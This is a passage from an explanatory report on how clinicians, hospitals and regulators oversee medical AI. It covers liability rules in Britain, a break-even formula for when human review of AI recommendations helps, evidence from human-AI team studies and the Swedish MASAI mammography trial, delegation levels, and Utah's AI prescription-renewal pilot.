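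The argument is still good for errors that a clinician could not reasonably have caught. Only the developer can correct a model that learned from too few gig workers' loan records or too few dark-skinned patients' moles. A hospital that installs a new make of scanner without testing the software on its images is better placed than the specialist to discover the fault. Holding the specialist liable in these cases compensates the patient but gives the developer and the hospital little reason to prevent the next error. It also puts the specialist in the moral crumple zone described earlier.

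Clinicians should arguably keep some responsibility too. Suppose a radiologist sees that a nodule has spiky edges, which suggest cancer, but discharges the patient because the software labelled it benign. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, the radiologist had the evidence to prevent the harm. If the developer paid for every such mistake, the radiologist would have one less reason to look carefully. The developer might also make the software flag almost everything to lower its own legal risk, leaving clinicians to dismiss the false alarms.

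It seems fairest to ask who could have prevented the error at a reasonable cost. Often more than one party could have, and proving it may require information about the model that only the developer has. A patient who has to sue three parties and obtain a company's test data could wait years for compensation, so any system of shared liability needs a simple way to pay the patient first.

### Britain in late 2026

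British negligence law uses the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that the test is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. A doctor can therefore defend either following or rejecting an AI recommendation if enough respected colleagues would have done the same. Whether they would have is harder to predict for a new tool, because the profession may not yet have agreed on how to use it.

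The National Health Service (NHS) has told its staff not to assume that the software's supplier will be held liable. Pulse Today's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reports that NHS England has warned in guidance that family doctors' practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from "ambient scribes", which turn a recorded consultation into notes. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, has issued its own guidance on liability and on how its schemes cover the use of AI.

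The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, does not treat every scribe as a device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it excludes products that only transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. As with the American exemption, the clinician's review must then provide some of the protection that regulation would otherwise provide. If a summary omits that a patient's pain spreads to both legs, the doctor who signs the note is the person most likely to notice.

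The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over the following year. The public broadly supported AI in healthcare provided that it met strong safety standards, people knew it was being used, and there was "meaningful human oversight". In workshops, 78 members of the public treated accuracy as the top priority and human oversight as a critical condition.

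The commission's report of September 10, 2026 proposes that new AI models start with a limited authorisation. Hospitals would use them under close supervision until they proved safe in practice. Monitoring would then continue for as long as a device was in use, which could reveal a gradual decline in performance that individual clinicians would miss.

The commission also found that many manufacturers declare their AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of device. Manufacturers can register these products themselves, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. Some of these products may need more scrutiny before clinicians use them.

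The report recommends dividing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts would set out which risks the manufacturer and the hospital each control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The contract for an eye-scan system, for instance, might require the manufacturer to report accuracy for each make of scanner and the hospital to announce any change of equipment. The specialist would still be responsible for looking at the scan.

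Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. This gap is significant because a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer can settle who pays whom, but does not by itself decide whether an injured patient has a claim against the manufacturer.

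The plan also includes training. Patient Safety Learning notes that health professionals who responded to the commission's call for evidence linked a lack of AI-specific training to a higher risk of automation bias. Training may well help, but hospitals would still need to measure which AI errors their staff catch.

The UK government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on October 6, according to its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), which sets out first steps for each. Until new rules follow, British clinicians work under the existing device regulations, their professional duties and the Bolam test.

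### The World Health Organization's guidance

Governments can use the World Health Organization's guidance as a model, but it is not binding. Its 2021 report, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, states that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The report proposes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during its development and use, with human supervision at set points before and after the algorithm runs. It also discusses funds that would compensate injured patients without proof of fault, which could spare them a long dispute between doctor, hospital and developer. The organisation's 2024 guidance on large AI models that handle text and images warns that automation bias may lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have found.

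## When the system is more accurate than the clinician, does checking every case still help?

Checking every case can still help, but only if clinicians are much more likely to overturn wrong advice than correct advice. The more accurate the system is, the larger that gap must be. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and a clinician corrects half of its errors but wrongly overturns one in 20 of its correct recommendations. That clinician adds about five errors for every one they remove.

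### The break-even point

Take a decision with two options, such as whether to treat a mole as malignant or benign, and define three numbers:

- *e* is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician corrects.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the clinician wrongly overturns.

After the check, two kinds of error remain: wrong recommendations that the clinician let through, and right ones that the clinician overturned.

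Final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without the check, the error rate would be *e*. Checking therefore helps only if the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

c / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every incorrect one. In the table, the clinician has *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, so *c*/*f* is 10.

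| System's error rate | Right recommendations per wrong one | Errors removed per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 100 | 40 | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 50 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 49 | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |
| 0.2% | 499 | 1 | 50 | 5.1% |

This clinician's checks prevent as many errors as they introduce when the system is wrong about 9% of the time. If the system were wrong 2% of the time, checking would do more harm than good once the clinician overturned more than 1% of its correct recommendations.

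If a clinician ignores the system and is right with probability *p* whether or not the system is right, then *c* = *p* and *f* = 1 − *p*, and the check helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the system. A less accurate clinician can still help by overriding rarely and for good reasons. For example, a clinician who corrects 30% of the system's errors and overturns 0.2% of its right recommendations would cut a 2% error rate to 1.6%.

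Few experiments report both how often clinicians stop unsafe recommendations and how often they stop safe ones. In the intensive care simulation described earlier, doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If stopping a safe recommendation were as harmful as following an unsafe one, their checking would be worthwhile only when more than 26% of the system's recommendations were unsafe.

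A hospital cannot assume that *c* and *f* will stay the same when it buys a better system. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*, but clinicians may also override the system less often, which would lower *f*.

### Unequal harms, more options and private information

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Multiplying the right-hand side by the average harm of the errors that checking adds, divided by the average harm of those it removes, accounts for this. With a 2% error rate and a *c*/*f* of 10, checking is worthwhile if the errors it removes are at least five times as harmful as those it adds.

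Checking still helps when a doctor orders a biopsy for a mole that the software called benign, but not when a doctor cancels a biopsy that the software recommended, because the main danger is then that the doctor is wrong and misses a cancer. A clinic could therefore let any doctor add a biopsy but ask for a second opinion before cancelling one.

When there are more than two options, a clinician can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Suppose clinicians reject half of the system's wrong diagnoses but replace only 60% of those with the correct one. Then *c* is 0.3, and with a 10% system error rate, checking raises the error rate to 11.5%. If every replacement were correct, *c* would be 0.5 and the error rate would fall to 9.5%. This may matter less for treatment decisions, since a doctor who replaces one acceptable drug with another has done no harm.

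The most important exception is when only the clinician has some relevant information, such as how the back-pain patient's legs felt after a 500-metre walk. Suppose this happens in 30 of 1,000 cases, and that those 30 include 9 of the system's 20 errors. With the same *c* and *f* as in the table, checking those 30 cases removes four or five errors and adds one, while checking the other 970 removes five or six and adds 48. A clinician who is less accurate than the system overall can therefore still improve on it in cases like those 30.

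### Adding a person to the AI

Whether combining a person with an AI "works" depends on what the combination is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

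| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

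Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with another team's experiment, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with the AI. The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks, so *c*/*f* had to exceed 2.7 for people using the AI to do better than the AI alone. It evidently did for the birds but not for the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

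In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most medical decision support. But many participants were students or online workers, and results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages cannot predict what will happen in a given clinic. The 2026 analysis has further weaknesses, because only 171 of its results included the AI's performance alone, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

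### The evidence from medicine

Reviews of medical studies appear more favourable, largely because they mostly examine whether AI helps clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and 121 (86%) reported positive findings. These findings included faster work and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as a measure of clinical effectiveness. Only 4 of the 26 studies on treatment decisions measured clinical outcomes in patients.

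Of the 88 studies on diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. Without that result, the other 31 could show that AI improved the clinicians' work, but not that clinicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

Trials that also test the AI alone have mostly failed to show a benefit from adding a physician. In the trial of ordinary GPT-4 mentioned earlier, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The redesigned system in the trial of answer order narrowed the gap to a few points, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a more accurate successor would leave physicians fewer errors to catch, and they would have to be more selective about overriding it.

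However, written cases put physicians at a disadvantage because they give physicians no information about the patient that the model lacks. On a ward, a physician may notice something that isn't in the model's input, such as the patient wincing when turning over.

Radiologists and AI can look at the same image, which makes the comparison fairer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard, about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at separating patients with and without a condition, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and did harm when it was uncertain.

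### Checking fewer cases

Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI should read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that the software should act alone on some cases and support the clinician on others.

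The break-even formula shows why this could work. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and marks 100 of them as uncertain, including 12 of the errors. Among those 100, only about seven recommendations are right for every wrong one, so a clinician with a *c*/*f* of 10 does more good than harm by checking them.

| Policy | Cases checked | Errors left per 1,000 | Time at two minutes per check |
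|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 20 | None |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 59 | 33 hours |
| Check uncertain cases | 100 | 18 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The improvement over no check is small, but the clinician could spend some of the 30 hours saved examining the uncertain patients properly, which should raise *c*. They would also see one error in every eight cases instead of one in every 50, which gives them more reason to stay alert.

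The other eight errors are dangerous because the system makes them with high confidence and nobody sees them. A model can assign high confidence to a prediction about a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Selective review also gives clinicians less routine practice, which could worsen deskilling.

A hospital can look for confident errors by auditing a random sample of the unchecked cases. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, it would need roughly 750 cases. At ten minutes each, the audit would take 125 hours. If 50 clinicians receive 10,000 recommendations in a week, spending two minutes checking each one would take 333 hours. Auditors should judge each case before seeing the system's answer, since it may sway them too.

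An audit does little for patients whose cases are not sampled, and it often comes too late for the others. But it shows whether the error rate is acceptable and which kinds of patients the system gets wrong, so that someone can fix the software or send similar patients to a clinician in future. The hospital-wide monitoring described earlier can detect a gradual decline in performance between audits.

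### A worked case: breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for varying the amount of checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes. In MASAI, an AI system gave each mammogram in the intervention group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

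*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final trial results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Sánchez gives the detection and workload figures from an earlier analysis of the trial.

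| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 cases against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Radiologists using AI therefore did far fewer readings without a large rise in the cancers they missed.

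The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI support. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, or 420 in all, compared with 355 in the other group. The groups were almost the same size, so most of the 65 extra cancers were probably ones that would otherwise have surfaced later or never caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

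ecancer also lists the trial's limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography device, and radiologists who were moderately to highly experienced. The trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas, either.

MASAI does not show that screening could do without radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of what they contribute. Researchers used AI to score old mammograms from a sample with an unusually high share of cancers. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 69 (7%) had an AI score below 10 and would have been missed if radiologists had not read the mammograms with those scores. If they had skipped only those scoring 1 to 5, they would have missed 15 cancers (1.6%) and avoided reading more than half of the images in the sample.

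These shares also depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A programme that reads low-scoring mammograms only once, or not at all, would need to recheck its threshold after every update.

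According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants continuous monitoring alongside any wider use.

### Five levels of delegation

If clinicians stop checking some cases, a hospital needs to specify what the software may do alone. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale. The illustrative examples in the table do not come from their paper.

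| Level | Name | Example with a blood-pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the treatment guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the prescription, which waits for a doctor's approval |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It renews the prescription alone, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It changes the dose over months as readings come in |

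The level applies to one action in one workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for renewals and A1 for new drugs. Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. The first is from A1 to A2, where the software starts to prepare actions that it could carry out, and a person must give explicit and informed approval for each one. The second is from A2 to A3, where the software no longer needs approval for each action.

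A doctor who approves 60 prepared prescriptions in four minutes is at A2 on paper, but the approvals are barely informed, so the patients get roughly the protection of A3. They may be worse off, because a hospital that openly chose A3 would know that it needed limits and audits. For each delegated task, Liu and Liu want a record of what the software may do and under which conditions, evidence from the place where the software is used, and a way to withdraw its authority if those conditions no longer hold. They do not treat a higher level as better, and they say that the scale still needs testing.

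### Prescription renewals in Utah

Most clinical AI is still at the lower levels of autonomy. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* reports that humans substantially supervise current deployments of systems that can carry out several steps, and finds no clear rule for how oversight should change as autonomy grows. Some narrow tasks are exceptions. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease.

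Utah has gone further by letting software prescribe. A chatbot from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). It asks patients about their medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The state waived laws that restrict prescribing to licensed professionals. Its medical licensing board had not expected the launch and asked in April for the pilot to stop, but the state refused. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

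*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) summarises early data that the state released in October. Reviewing physicians agreed with the chatbot in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Utah plans to reduce human oversight in stages if the pilot meets its safety thresholds. A renewal is at A2 if a doctor must approve it before it goes out, and at A3 if a doctor reviews it afterwards or not at all.

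These figures allow a rough test of the first review. Suppose the second review was always right, which means the chatbot was wrong in 3% of cases, and that the first reviewers caught all of those errors. The chatbot must then have been right in the other 6% of cases they objected to. If their objections had been final, the error rate would have been 6% instead of 3%.

The first review is still worthwhile if a wrong renewal is more than twice as harmful as an unnecessary objection. That seems likely, because a wrong renewal could leave a patient on a dangerous drug, while an unnecessary objection sends the patient to a doctor. The second reviewers may also have deferred to the chatbot too easily. As Yesil points out, agreement between doctors and software does not show that patients avoid harm over time.

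### The case for keeping the clinician

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, argued in October 2026 that clinicians must keep decisions about treatment however accurate AI becomes. Rodman also worked on the trial of answer order, in which the model alone scored highest, so the argument does not rest on doubts about what AI can do. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their commentary at length. It runs roughly as follows:

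1. A diagnosis can be correct or incorrect, but a treatment plan has to fit the patient's goals and circumstances, and someone must choose which risks this patient should accept.
2. Guidelines and trials reflect the people whom researchers studied. Many patients differ from them, so departing from the "technically correct answer is often good medicine".
3. Someone has to answer for that departure.
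4. A clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.
5. AI can therefore improve the information behind the decision but cannot own what follows.

The break-even formula assumes that each case has a right answer, but the best choice can depend on the patient's goals. Two people with the same 28% chance of doing well after back surgery may reasonably choose differently, because one would risk a great deal to work again and the other dreads an operation. Nobody can calculate an error rate for the recommendation "operate" without knowing what each of them wants.

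The point about having a stake is weaker. A clinician's stake can also distort a decision, for instance when fear of a lawsuit leads to tests the patient doesn't need. Software could also ask patients about their goals, and might do so more patiently than a doctor who has only ten minutes. Software can't be held to account, but a hospital or manufacturer can.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that clinicians truly own a decision only if they still reason about it. A doctor who approves prepared orders without reading them does not. Their argument does not require doctors to recheck every diagnosis, since they want physicians to welcome AI's growing accuracy. A hospital could accept their whole argument and still let software clear normal X-rays alone, while doctors spend the time they save discussing treatment.

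Prescription renewals are harder to classify. Most continue a plan the doctor and patient have already agreed on, but each renewal is also a decision that the plan still suits the patient. If a woman of 80 has started to feel dizzy on her blood-pressure tablets, the chatbot can find out only if it asks or she mentions it. A doctor who sees her might notice her steadying herself on the desk as she stands up.
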